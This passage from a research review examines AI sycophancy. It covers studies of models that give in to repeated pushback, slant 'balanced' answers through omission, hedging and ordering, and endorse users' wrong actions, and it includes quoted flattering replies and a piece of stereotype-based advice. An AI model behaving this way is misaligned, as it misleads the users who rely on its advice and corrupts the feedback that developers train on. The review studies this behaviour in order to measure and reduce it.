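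The contrast between the roles is less clear than this suggests, because the two roles were measured differently. In the debates, the judge treated hedging, questions and acknowledgements as signs of openness. Advice also became more tentative when the model had a profile, so profiles softened the models' language in both roles. Nobody measured whether the debaters also challenged the user's framing more. On the moral-judgement questions, which Kelley and Riedl also class as advice, profiles did not change how much the models accepted the user's framing or how much blame they assigned. So the evidence that profiles make advisers more independent comes from only one of the two advice datasets.

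Those moral questions came from the same Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues used in their study, which found that memory profiles made three models much more willing to excuse the user. The results likely differ in part because Jain and colleagues told the models to personalize, while Kelley and Riedl only supplied the profile. The studies also used different models and measures, so confirming this explanation would require an experiment that varied only the instruction.

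### Repeated pushback

Kelley and Riedl also ran ten-round debates in which Alibaba's Qwen3 235B played both the defender and the challenger. The defender abandoned its position more often as the rounds went on. It was no more likely to do so when it knew the challenger's profile, but it did so significantly more often when the challenger built its rebuttals from personal experience, such as the effect of the issue on its family.

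*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in longer conversations. A simulated user defended a false belief for up to 25 turns, answering the model's last reply with a new argument each time. The belief was a factual error in one set of 100 conversations and a stereotype about a group of people in another. The study counted a model as having collapsed if it stated the belief in its own voice as a general truth.

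| Model | Factual error, by turn 5 | Factual error, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

In 2 to 8% of the conversations about factual errors, the model did not give the right answer at the start. In all the other collapses, it gave the right answer first and abandoned it later. For example, one user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but gave in on the twelfth turn.

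The content of the pushback mattered as well as its length. Emotional appeals weakened the model's position on 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 20% for faulty logical arguments and 22% for plain disagreement. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have used emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening. But the result fits Kelley and Riedl's finding about personal experience.

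Few users would argue with an assistant about traffic lights for 25 turns, and a collapse leaves a visible contradiction in the transcript. Role slippage looks more like some of the cases that Tang and colleagues did not count as collapses. In one, a user had introduced the stereotype that Vietnamese people are generally thieves. The model said that the user didn't have to believe this of everyone in the country, but should act as if it were true. It gave the advice that someone who believed the stereotype would want, without ever asserting the stereotype itself.

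Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, used shorter and more ordinary conversations. A simulated user sent five messages, which might repeat a request, mention personal experience or gently object. For example, a team lead might want help writing a complaint accusing a colleague of deliberately missing a deadline, without any evidence of intent. A model failed if it gave up a well-supported position without a new reason, weighed the evidence unfairly, or wrote a draft that claimed more than the evidence supported.

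Across 390 such scenarios, the failure rates of eight models ranged from 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash), with GPT-6 Astra at 27% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 49%. The most common failure was giving way to pressure, which models did in 33% of conversations on average. They weighed evidence unfairly in 18%, a failure closer to the omissions involved in role slippage. These rates probably overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues favoured scenarios on which one of the eight, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had already failed.

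The AI judge quoted the clearest example of each failure, and 94% of these examples came after the first reply. Some failures may have begun earlier in a milder form, but a test that stopped at the first reply would still have missed most of them.

### Whether a persona holds the assistant in place

Fu and colleagues tested whether a firm identity makes a model harder to move. They gave five of their models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts. They then repeated the experiment with the same user cues.

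The persona had a large effect on the models' stances, explaining roughly 11 to 25% of the variance in their stance scores. But it explained at most 1.3% of the variance in how far the user's identity or opinion then shifted those stances.

Suppose that an assistant with no persona scores −2 on an event, and a conservative user moves it to +2. With a left-wing persona, it might start at −6. If the persona anchored it, the same user might move it only to −5. Fu and colleagues' result is closer to a move from −6 to −2. The answer is further left than it would have been without the persona, but the user has still moved it by four points. The small percentage therefore means that users had about the same influence with or without a persona, not that they had little influence.

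Kelley and Riedl's finding that a profile has different effects in different roles is compatible with this, because the two studies use "role" in different senses. Fu and colleagues changed the model's politics but kept its task, commenting on a news item, the same. Kelley and Riedl changed the task from giving advice to defending a position. A political persona affects which side the model starts on, while the task affects how it uses information about the user. Role slippage is a change in how the assistant treats evidence against the user, which a persona doesn't specify, so an assistant with a centrist persona could still lean left for one user and right for the next.

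Kelley and Riedl's results don't show that declaring an adviser's role would work, either. They gave advisers and debaters different questions, and never gave a model the same question under two roles. They came closest in the scenarios about long-term goals, where they told the model in the prompt that it was designed to help a client achieve a particular goal and gave it the relevant facts. The model still went along more and more with what the client wanted in the moment over ten rounds of pressure. But they also explained in the prompt why agreeing would be tempting and told the model to consider the client's immediate concerns, which may have encouraged some of the drift.

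### Telling the model how to behave

There is stronger evidence for rules about conduct than for personas. In the *FIGS* tests described above, the models had a system prompt of about 2,000 words that cast them as a warm, witty "AI friend" and included an instruction to avoid sycophantic flattery. They still failed 26 to 64% of the time.

Pulipaka and colleagues then tried a second long prompt that put accuracy first. It told the models to hold their position under pressure and to keep their conclusions in proportion to the evidence. The failure rate fell for every model, to between 1% and 22%, and unfair weighing of evidence also became less common. But drift still built up over the conversation. The remaining failures were just as concentrated in the later replies, with about a third of the clearest examples in the fifth and last.

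The accuracy prompt also made some models colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, failed to respond properly to users' feelings in 42% of the scenarios designed to test this, up from 5%. A third prompt kept the rules about pressure and evidence but allowed more warmth. It cut sycophancy by about half or more in the four models that received it, without making them colder, though it was less effective than the accuracy prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned this prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may not work as well elsewhere.

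They also tried two much shorter prompts on 100 of the sycophancy scenarios. One was a 60-word list of rules, such as saying only what the evidence supports and revising a position only for new evidence or a sound counterargument. The other was 164 words long and gave similar rules, but also assigned a role. It described the model as "a direct and honest assistant" whose job was to give its genuine assessment rather than the answer the user wanted. The table shows how often each model was sycophantic.

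| Prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI friend" | 75% | 45% | 29% | 56% |
| Long accuracy prompt | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Short rules, no role | 24% | 18% | 5% | 31% |
| Short rules and a role | 14% | 21% | 7% | 25% |

The short rules worked well without a declared role. With a declared role added, two models had fewer failures and the other two had slightly more. This comparison is rough because the two short prompts also differed in length and in how much warmth they allowed. Both also removed the "AI friend" persona, which may explain part of the improvement over the original prompt.

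None of these prompts told a model to be a neutral adviser. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes closer, with an AI designed to remain impartial and present several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Text analysis and participants' impressions confirmed that it behaved as intended. But the study compared how this AI and one designed to agree with users affected people. It did not test whether an instruction to be impartial makes an ordinary assistant less likely to shift toward the user's side.

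A direct test would put the same contested question, such as whether schools should ban phones, to one model under four system prompts. The first would declare the model a neutral adviser, the second would tell it to report the strongest evidence against the user's view, the third would do both, and the fourth would do neither. Simulated users on each side would then push back for ten turns, and researchers would compare what the model told each side after every reply. If the declaration works, the model should still be telling supporters and opponents of a ban about the same studies at the end.

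## How an accurate, balanced-looking answer can argue for one side

An assistant can slant an answer without stating anything false. It can leave out one side's evidence (selection bias), or report both sides but favour one through wording, order or unequal hedging (framing bias). Many answers combine the two.

### Ten findings on a four-day week

Suppose a manager who favours a four-day week asks an assistant for a balanced assessment of whether it would help his company. Ten findings from other companies are relevant, and all are true. Five support the change: resignations, sick leave and staff-reported burnout fell, while job applications and output per hour rose. The other five count against it: customers waited longer for replies, overtime costs rose, projects ran late more often, part-time staff complained of unfairness, and some early gains faded within a year.

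Suppose also that the findings are independent, and that each favourable one should double the odds that the change would help and each adverse one should halve them. If the manager starts at even odds and hears all ten, the five favourable and five adverse findings should cancel out. If the assistant reports the five favourable findings and only the adverse one about waiting times, the odds become 2⁵ × ½ = 16 to 1, a 94% probability that the change would help.

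The manager interprets the numbers correctly, but he mistakenly treats the six findings as a fair sample. He has no reason to doubt that they are, since he asked for balance. Six findings drawn at random from the ten would include all five favourable ones only about 2% of the time.

The single adverse finding does little to weaken the case. Without it, the odds would be 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. But including it makes the answer look as though the assistant has considered both sides.

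### The forms that slant can take

Bhattacharjee and colleagues list seven ways in which an answer can wrongly endorse a user's view. Two are easy to spot, because the assistant either agrees outright or drops a sound position when the user pushes back. The other five are subtler:

- leaving out relevant concerns because raising them would be uncomfortable
- agreeing implicitly, through hedged language, "balanced" framing or leading questions
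- matching the user's certainty instead of the strength of the evidence
- deferring to the user's judgement when the assistant should engage critically
- hedging a correct claim to avoid seeming dismissive of people outside the conversation

The table shows how the assistant could use some of these methods, and a few related ones, in its answer to the manager.

| Method | What the assistant could write |
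|---|---|
| Omission | All five favourable findings, and only the adverse one about waiting times |
| Unequal hedging | "Resignations fell", but "some customers may have noticed slower replies" |
| Playing down a cost | "Overtime costs rose, but this is manageable" |
| Order and last word | Benefits first, costs in the middle, and "Overall, a promising step" at the end |
| Unequal depth | A paragraph on resignations, with figures and an example, and half a sentence on late projects |
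| Leading question | "Which day off would suit your team best?" |
| "Balanced" layout | Equal headings for benefits and challenges, with a solution after every challenge and no doubts after any benefit |

Unequal hedging can have as much effect as omission. Suppose the assistant reports all ten findings but hedges the adverse ones, so the manager cuts the odds by a third for each of them instead of by half. He ends up at about 4.2 to 1, or 81%. He would have reached almost the same figure, 80%, if the assistant had stated the findings plainly but left out two of the adverse ones.

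An assistant can fairly call a cost "manageable" if it has a reason to think so. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), which classifies the ways models rationalize a biased choice, counts such remarks as a fault only when the model gives no real justification. The manager's assistant could justify the word by comparing the overtime bill with the savings from lower staff turnover.

People often take what comes first as a sign of what matters most, and the closing line shapes how they interpret the rest. Order would make no difference to an ideal reasoner, who would multiply the same ten numbers and get the same result. A leading question can favor one side without making any claim about the evidence. "Which day off would suit your team best?" assumes the decision has been made, so a manager who answers it has moved on to planning.

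A two-sided layout can mislead when the evidence isn't evenly divided. In one of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism. The sycophantic reply mentions "various theories" and calls the scientific picture complex and still debated. It never endorses the user's belief, but it protects that belief from correction by presenting a settled question as open. Similarly, if nine of the ten findings on the four-day week had been favourable, they would have supported odds of 256 to 1, but an answer that gave one finding from each side would have left the manager at even odds. A balanced answer therefore weights each side according to the evidence, which may mean giving them very unequal space.

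### Which of these methods models use

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) measured several kinds of slant separately. It used 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, such as whether to join a health insurance plan, each with three favourable and three adverse facts. Each model summarized the same six facts twice, once with a system prompt that asked for a neutral summary and once with a prompt that gave it an institutional role and a goal, such as increasing enrolment. Neither prompt asked the model to mislead anyone.

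The 12 model configurations included 99.6% of adverse facts in the neutral summaries and 98.5% in those written with a goal, but the goal changed how they presented the facts. With a goal, all 12 put favourable facts earlier and worded the facts more favourably. The share of favourable–adverse pairs in which the favourable fact came first rose by about 11 percentage points on average. Seven configurations also gave significantly more of their text to the favourable side.

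In the insurance example, the neutral summary gave the family's maximum annual cost as $8,900. The other called it "just $8,900" and described the plan's refusal to cover most out-of-network care as an "emergency safety net". In a scenario about compostable packaging, one model kept every drawback but listed them under a heading about solutions, suggested a fix for each of the main ones, and ended by recommending a pilot. A check that only counted facts would have passed both summaries.

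Readers noticed some of this distortion when they had the full list of facts, which an ordinary user does not have. Two annotators judged which summary in each pair gave a more favourable impression than the facts warranted. They chose the goal-driven summary in 56% of judgements on the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, and in 14% on the 25 with the lowest.

These models were serving an institution's stated goal, so the experiment doesn't show that they would slant a summary in the same way for a user. The experiment also probably understates how often assistants leave out relevant facts. A model asked to summarize six facts has little reason to drop any, whereas an assistant answering the manager from scratch has to choose which of many findings to mention. When Fu and colleagues asked models to comment on an event rather than summarize it, the models left out one side's evidence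 much more often if the user had stated an opinion.

The legal scenarios in *JANUS* produced almost no distortion in most models, and Giannouris and colleagues suggest that the subject prompts a more cautious style. But *DLawBench* (2026), which tests models in multi-turn legal consultations, found that models could take a client's account as their premise and then support it with real legal knowledge. The benchmark can detect this because it compares the advice with the court record as well as what the client said. Without that record, the advice would look attentive and competent. If the manager said people were resigning because of long hours, his assistant could do the same. It might explain accurately how a shorter week reduces hours, without asking whether pay was the real cause.

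### Why checking quotations cannot catch it

Checking an assistant's citations one at a time can't reveal a one-sided selection of evidence. If the assistant must cite its sources, a checker can confirm that each quotation is genuine and supports the sentence it accompanies. All six quotations in the manager's case would pass, because the fault lies in which six of the ten findings the assistant chose.

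Researchers recognized this limit early. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) described GopherCite, a DeepMind model that found web pages through Google and backed each answer with a quotation. The software allowed only word-for-word quotations from the page. Human raters judged the answers both plausible and supported by the quotation for 80% of one set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations.

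A supporting quotation did not guarantee that GopherCite's answer was true. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, raters found 59% of one version's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and correctly quoted a page about the company's slogan.

A fact-checker could catch the claim about wings, but cherry-picking is harder to spot because the claims may all be true. Menick and colleagues pointed out that a study can seem convincing to a reader who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. They suggested having a second AI system look for quotations against the claim. That would help the manager by bringing in findings from outside the answer, which a citation check never does.

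In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate but one-sided sources affect systems that retrieve documents from a collection and write an answer from them. They added documents to the collection that argued for only one side of 42 contested topics. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added documents and, after resolving disagreements, judged that all 252 made verifiable claims that their sources supported.

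The team then asked 210 questions and scored each answer +1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. When the added documents made up an average of 19% of those on a topic, the mean score was +0.37 if they supported the proposition and −0.33 if they opposed it. Even at 6%, the means were +0.12 and −0.13. The model read five documents per question, and at 19% the team had added fewer than two of these on average. Four other models also shifted towards the side the added documents supported.

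An instruction to weigh both sides helped only a little. At the 19% level, it reduced the favourable shift from +0.37 to +0.26. A more even set of documents alone reduced it to +0.15, and combining the two reduced it to +0.02. This makes sense, because a model that must answer from the supplied documents can't report arguments that none of them contain.

The usual quality checks, for accuracy and support from sources, can miss an improvement in how well an answer covers the arguments. In a further test, an AI grader scored two sets of answers on a five-point scale. Both sets drew on the original collection, with no added documents, but the second was written from a more even selection and with an instruction to weigh both sides. Coverage of the arguments rose from 4.00 to 4.51, while support from sources went from 4.81 to 4.79 and accuracy from 4.79 to 4.76.

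In that study, the researchers made the sources one-sided, but an assistant that runs its own searches can gather one-sided sources on its own. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audited tools that search the web and write cited reports. It found that answers to debate-style questions were one-sided 55% of the time for GPT-5's research mode, 63% for YouChat's and 95% for Copilot's.

*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an early document that supports one side can lead an AI agent to search for similar material and open more supporting results. The agent may then stop before it finds any counterevidence. Its report can be faithful to everything it read and still misrepresent the available evidence.

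One experiment used 200 questions from medical reviews to test the effect of an accidental early lead for one side. For each question, two models searched a fixed pool of studies, each scored from −1 to +1 for the direction of its evidence. Putting the supporting studies first in the search results, instead of the opposing ones, changed the average score of the studies the models read by about 0.24 points, although the pool was the same.

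The experiment varied the order of results and didn't test the user's opinion, but that opinion could easily lead an assistant to see one side's documents first. An assistant that searches for "benefits of a four-day week" because the manager sounded keen will begin with supporting documents. Xiao and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from the report alone whether a slant came from what the search returned, which documents the agent opened or when it stopped. Their method for estimating what all the available documents support requires a list of those documents and a log of the agent's choices, which a reader of the finished report doesn't have.

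### Why a rational reader becomes more confident

Selected evidence could mislead the manager even if he were not biased toward what he wanted to hear. Batista and Griffiths (2026) show how this can happen in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, using an ideal reasoner who updates beliefs correctly by Bayes' rule. The reasoner's only mistake is to assume that the assistant's examples are a fair sample of the world.

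Let h be a hypothesis and d₀ what the user knows at the start, so that p(h | d₀) is the user's initial belief in h. The user picks a hypothesis, h*, with a probability equal to their belief in it, and tells the assistant. The assistant replies with a new piece of data, d₁, and the user updates:

p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) / S

Here S is the sum of p(d₁ | h′) × p(h′ | d₀) over every hypothesis h′. Dividing by S makes the new beliefs add up to one.

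If the assistant ignores h* and draws its data from the world, the user learns. Each new piece of data d adds ln p(d | h) to the score of hypothesis h, and after many pieces, the hypothesis whose predictions best match the real process has the highest score. If one hypothesis is exactly right, the user's belief in it approaches 100%.

Now suppose the assistant draws its data from p(d | h*), and so gives the kind of example one would expect to see if the user were right. To find the average belief after one reply, multiply the updated belief by the probability of that reply and add up over all possible replies. The probability of receiving d₁, averaged over the hypotheses the user might have named, is the sum of p(d₁ | h*) × p(h* | d₀). This is the same sum as S, so the two cancel:

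average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = sum over d₁ of p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) = p(h | d₀)

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible replies under h add up to one. The reply therefore leaves users' average belief unchanged. The same argument applies to every later reply, so a longer conversation brings users no closer to the truth as a group.

However, an individual user who keeps receiving data drawn from h* becomes steadily more certain of h*, whether or not h* is true.

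For example, suppose many managers each think it 60% likely that a four-day week would help. Following the model, 60% of them tell the assistant that it would help, and 40% say that it wouldn't. If it would help, two-thirds of findings should be favourable, and if it wouldn't, one-third should be, so each favourable finding still doubles the odds that it would help, and each unfavourable one halves them. The assistant makes two-thirds of the findings favourable for managers who say it would help, and one-third for those who say it wouldn't.

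After one finding, the 53% of managers who have heard something favourable rise to 75% confidence that the change would help, while the 47% who have heard something adverse fall to 43%. The average is still 60%. After many findings, nearly all the managers who said it would help are almost certain that it would, and nearly all the others are almost certain that it wouldn't. The average remains 60%, and whether the change actually helps has had no effect on what either group believes. If the assistant had drawn its findings from the world, and the change did not help, both groups' confidence would have approached zero.

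The selection in this example is mild. The assistant gives a supporter two favourable findings for every adverse one, while the first manager received five to one. The supporter would also become falsely certain, but more slowly.

The result that average belief doesn't change depends on users naming hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. If all the managers named the view they thought more likely, the average would rise to 64% after one finding, again whether or not the change helped. Under either assumption, an individual's confidence grows only if they take the examples for a fair sample, and users who know that the assistant selects the examples might discount them.

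### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people recruited online, using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people first think of something narrower, such as "increases by two". Over three rounds, each participant stated a guess, rated its likelihood from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The first sequence was always 2-4-6, so the chatbot chose only two.

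The researchers assigned participants to one of five versions of the chatbot. One showed sequences that fitted both the rule and the participant's guess, such as 8-10-12 when the guess was "increases by two". Another showed sequences that fitted the rule but not the guess, such as 2-8-14. A third showed random even numbers from a prepared list. The default version had no instructions on how to choose sequences, and the last had instructions to validate the participant's thinking enthusiastically.

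| Sequences the chatbot gave | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default chatbot's own choice | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In the fifth group, which used the enthusiastic chatbot, 11.8% found the rule. The default chatbot and the one designed to confirm guesses had similar effects, with no statistically significant differences between them. People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. Participants who never found the rule still became 10.5 points more confident, on average, when the chatbot confirmed their guesses.

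Contradicting people was less useful than giving them a fair sample. People shown sequences chosen to disprove their guess discovered the rule half as often as those shown random sequences. They did better than people shown confirming sequences (14.1% against 8.4%), but that difference could be due to chance. A sequence like 2-8-14 rules out "increases by two" but may suggest "increases by six", which is no better. Likewise, an assistant that listed only the drawbacks of a four-day week would serve the manager much less well than one that reported all ten findings.

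In the random group, 16% of people dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group. Those who left may have been the most confused, which would make the random group's results look better, but this is unlikely to explain a 24-point gap in discovery.

The puzzle is a good test of selection because the confirming, contradicting and random sequences all fit the true rule, so the large differences in confidence between those three groups came from which true examples people saw. Selection works the same way in the manager's answer, and in the puzzle it took only two examples to affect people's confidence.

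The experiment is a poor guide to how large the effect would be in real advice. The median participant spent about five minutes on a game with nothing at stake, and had no strong prior opinion about even numbers. The manager may hold his view more firmly, which leaves less room for his confidence to rise, and he can also ask for the drawbacks or talk to someone who has tried a shorter week. Unlike the game, his question has no hidden rule to find. A closer test would give some managers all ten findings and others a selected six, then compare each group's confidence with the level that all ten findings justify.

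## Why users mistake agreement for neutrality

Users can correct for a slant only if they suspect one, and many people turn to AI for advice because they assume it is impartial. One user told The New York Times in 2023 that a chatbot's replies came from "analysis and data, not human emotions", according to The Star's *Seeking a sounding board beware the eager to please chatbot* (2026). Researchers call this assumption the machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are more objective than people because they lack human biases. It can lead users to judge an assistant impartial however it behaves.

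### How often assistants take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal advice, where an assistant can side with the user without getting any fact wrong. They put 11,587 prompts to 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. An AI judge identified the answers that explicitly endorsed the user's action and those that explicitly did not. The endorsement rate is the share of these answers that endorsed the action.

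| Type of prompt | Number of prompts | Models' endorsement rate | Human endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 87% | 39% |
| Reddit posts whose authors the forum judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Statements describing harmful, dishonest or illegal acts | 6,560 | 47% | not measured |

Cheng and colleagues write that the models affirmed users "49% more often" than humans did, and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeats the figure. The difference is actually about 49 percentage points, the average of the gaps in the first two rows. A 49% increase on the human rate for general advice would give only 58%. The human rate in the second row is zero because of how the researchers chose the posts.

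Most answers to the other two kinds of prompt did not count towards these rates because they gave no explicit verdict. The median model gave one on only 885 of the general requests and 1,432 of the harmful statements. The remaining answers weren't necessarily neutral. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a user who says "I think X. What should I do?" An assistant that offers suggestions without questioning X has implicitly accepted it. The rates may be different for current assistants, since the models tested included older ones such as GPT-4o.

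### How a supportive answer changes people's judgment

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum. The forum had judged the poster wrong, while GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a reply that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum, then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how right they felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing.

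In the third experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with an AI set up either to endorse their actions or to disapprove of them. The table shows the difference in average ratings between the two groups.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.04 points (62% higher) | −1.45 points (28% lower) |
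| Imagined dilemma, with the reply credited to a human or an AI (801 people) | +1.53 points (43% higher) | −1.03 points (21% lower) |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat (800 people) | +1.04 points (25% higher) | −0.49 points (10% lower) |

The percentages compare average ratings, not numbers of people. In the first row, for example, the average rating for feeling in the right was about 3.3 with disapproval and 5.3 with endorsement. The live chat is the best guide to ordinary use, and it had the smallest effects, perhaps because people know far more about their own conflicts than about a stranger's. The researchers had also asked for fairly minor conflicts, to avoid distressing anyone.

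The messages participants wrote showed a similar difference. About 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

These experiments can't show how much of the difference came from endorsement, because disapproval may have caused some of it by pushing people the other way. A group that received neutral replies would have helped separate the two effects. But Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. This is a problem for a neutral adviser, because a user who already favours one side may take a lack of objection as support.

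The endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. In a quarrel, that is often the most important evidence against the user, so these replies were selective with evidence as well as approving. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the omission helps explain why people became less willing to make amends, though they did not test this directly.

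### What users noticed

Participants described the endorsing and disapproving AIs as objective at the same rate, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. Many called an endorsing AI "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view.

The wording probably helped to hide the endorsement, because models rarely told users outright that they were right. One user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, and asked whether this was wrong. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship beyond money. This sounds like analysis, but it gives the user a flattering motive and leaves out how the girlfriend might feel.

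In the first experiment, half the replies were warm and informal and half were neutral and machine-like. Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference between the two styles in how much endorsement changed people's sense of being right or their willingness to repair. Removing compliments and exclamation marks may therefore make an assistant less pleasant but no less persuasive.

Endorsement raised participants' trust in the adviser's integrity slightly less when the reply was warm. The result only just reached statistical significance, but it is consistent with open friendliness making some readers a little more suspicious of praise.

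In the second experiment, endorsement did more to convince participants that they were right, and to make them less willing to make amends, when they considered the adviser more objective. This is worrying because the people most influenced by the advice also had the least apparent reason to check it. But the researchers did not assign participants to see the adviser as objective, so being persuaded by a reply may instead have led people to conclude that its author was fair.

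The same experiment shows that distrust alone offers little protection. Participants trusted a reply less when the researchers said it came from an AI instead of a person, but it influenced them just as much. Labelling a reply as AI-written doesn't show readers which side the advice favours, so the result doesn't settle whether a more specific warning would work.

Stanford also quotes Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, as saying that users know models flatter people but don't realize the flattery is making them more self-centred and dogmatic. This is compatible with the objectivity ratings, because a person can know that assistants often flatter users and still believe that a particular answer is fair.

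### Agreement and bias in political conversations

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political questions with 3,285 people. Participants considered the chatbots that agreed with them unbiased and those that disagreed highly biased.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans briefly discussed gun control or, in a control group, cats and dogs with a chatbot. The gun control chatbots all used GPT-4o and had instructions to validate the participant's view, instructions to question it and introduce other perspectives, or no special instructions. Participants rated their support for gun control and how certain they were before and after the conversation. The second experiment repeated the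 design with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and questions about abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Talking with the agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while talking with the disagreeable one had the opposite effect. The agreeable chatbot also made people more likely to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

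An agreeable chatbot usually validates the user's view and supplies facts that support it. In the third experiment, the researchers separated these effects by testing two versions each of the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots. One version gave facts about the topic, while the other validated or disagreed with the participant without giving any. The 1,183 participants used chatbots based on GPT-5, Claude or Gemini.

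Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts drove the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation drove enjoyment. Validation alone does not explain the increase in extremity, because the version without facts had less effect than the version with them.

In role slippage, users may enjoy the assistant's validation, but they are persuaded mainly by the evidence it selects. If an assistant stopped telling the school governor that her concern about phones is understandable, she might like it less. But it would probably be nearly as persuasive if it still described only the three studies that found gains.

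Rathje and colleagues found a difference in perceived bias, but Cheng and colleagues found none in perceived objectivity. The topics may explain part of this, since an adviser can seem objective about a quarrel, while few people expect objectivity in politics. The strength of participants' views may matter too, since many of Cheng and colleagues' participants were judging someone else's dilemma, whereas Rathje and colleagues asked about well-known political disputes.

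### Why support does not look partisan

To judge whether an answer is slanted, people need some idea of what a fair answer would contain, and they usually get that idea from what they already believe. Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed this in 1985 with television news about a massacre in Beirut. Pro-Israeli and pro-Arab viewers watched the same coverage, and each group thought it was biased against its side.

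This can happen even if the listener reasons carefully. Suppose the manager in the previous section is 80% sure that a four-day week would help his company. He thinks there is an 80% chance that an adviser is honest, a 10% chance that it is a flatterer who always agrees, and a 10% chance that it is a contrarian who always disagrees. He also believes that an honest adviser gets such questions right nine times in ten. By his reckoning, an honest adviser would agree with him 74% of the time:

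0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

If the adviser agrees with him, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that it is honest:

(0.8 × 0.74) / (0.8 × 0.74 + 0.1) = 86%

If it disagrees, the probability falls:

(0.8 × 0.26) / (0.8 × 0.26 + 0.1) = 68%

The manager was equally wary of flatterers and contrarians, but agreement has raised his trust and disagreement has lowered it. The difference grows with his confidence. If he had been 95% sure of his view, his trust would have been 87% after agreement and 53% after disagreement. If he had been undecided, it would have stayed at 80% either way. This could help explain why people with firm political views saw disagreement as biased, while people imagining a stranger's quarrel described both kinds of AI as equally objective.

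Knowing that assistants flatter people may not be enough to correct this. Suppose the manager, still 80% sure of his view, thinks an adviser has a 30% chance of being a flatterer, a 10% chance of being a contrarian and a 60% chance of being honest. His trust in the adviser would be 60% if it agreed with him and 61% if it disagreed. He would be much more suspicious of flattery than before, but would still trust an adviser that agreed with him about as much as one that didn't.

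A real answer gives the manager more to examine than the bare verdict assumed in the calculation, but the details may not help him much. He already knows the arguments for a shorter week, so he may read them as background and recognize only the objections as arguments. He also can't see which findings the assistant left out.

### Why user ratings are a poor safeguard

Asking users whether they were satisfied with an answer can reward undisclosed advocacy rather than catch it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and said they were about 13% more likely to return to the adviser with similar questions. They also expressed 6 to 9% more trust in its competence and integrity. A developer who trains on such ratings can carry the users' mistake into later models.

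Asking users directly whether an answer was balanced may not work either. If they call slanted and fair answers objective at the same rate, their ratings don't distinguish the two. If they consider agreement unbiased and disagreement biased, as in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, a developer who relies on the ratings may choose the more slanted assistant.

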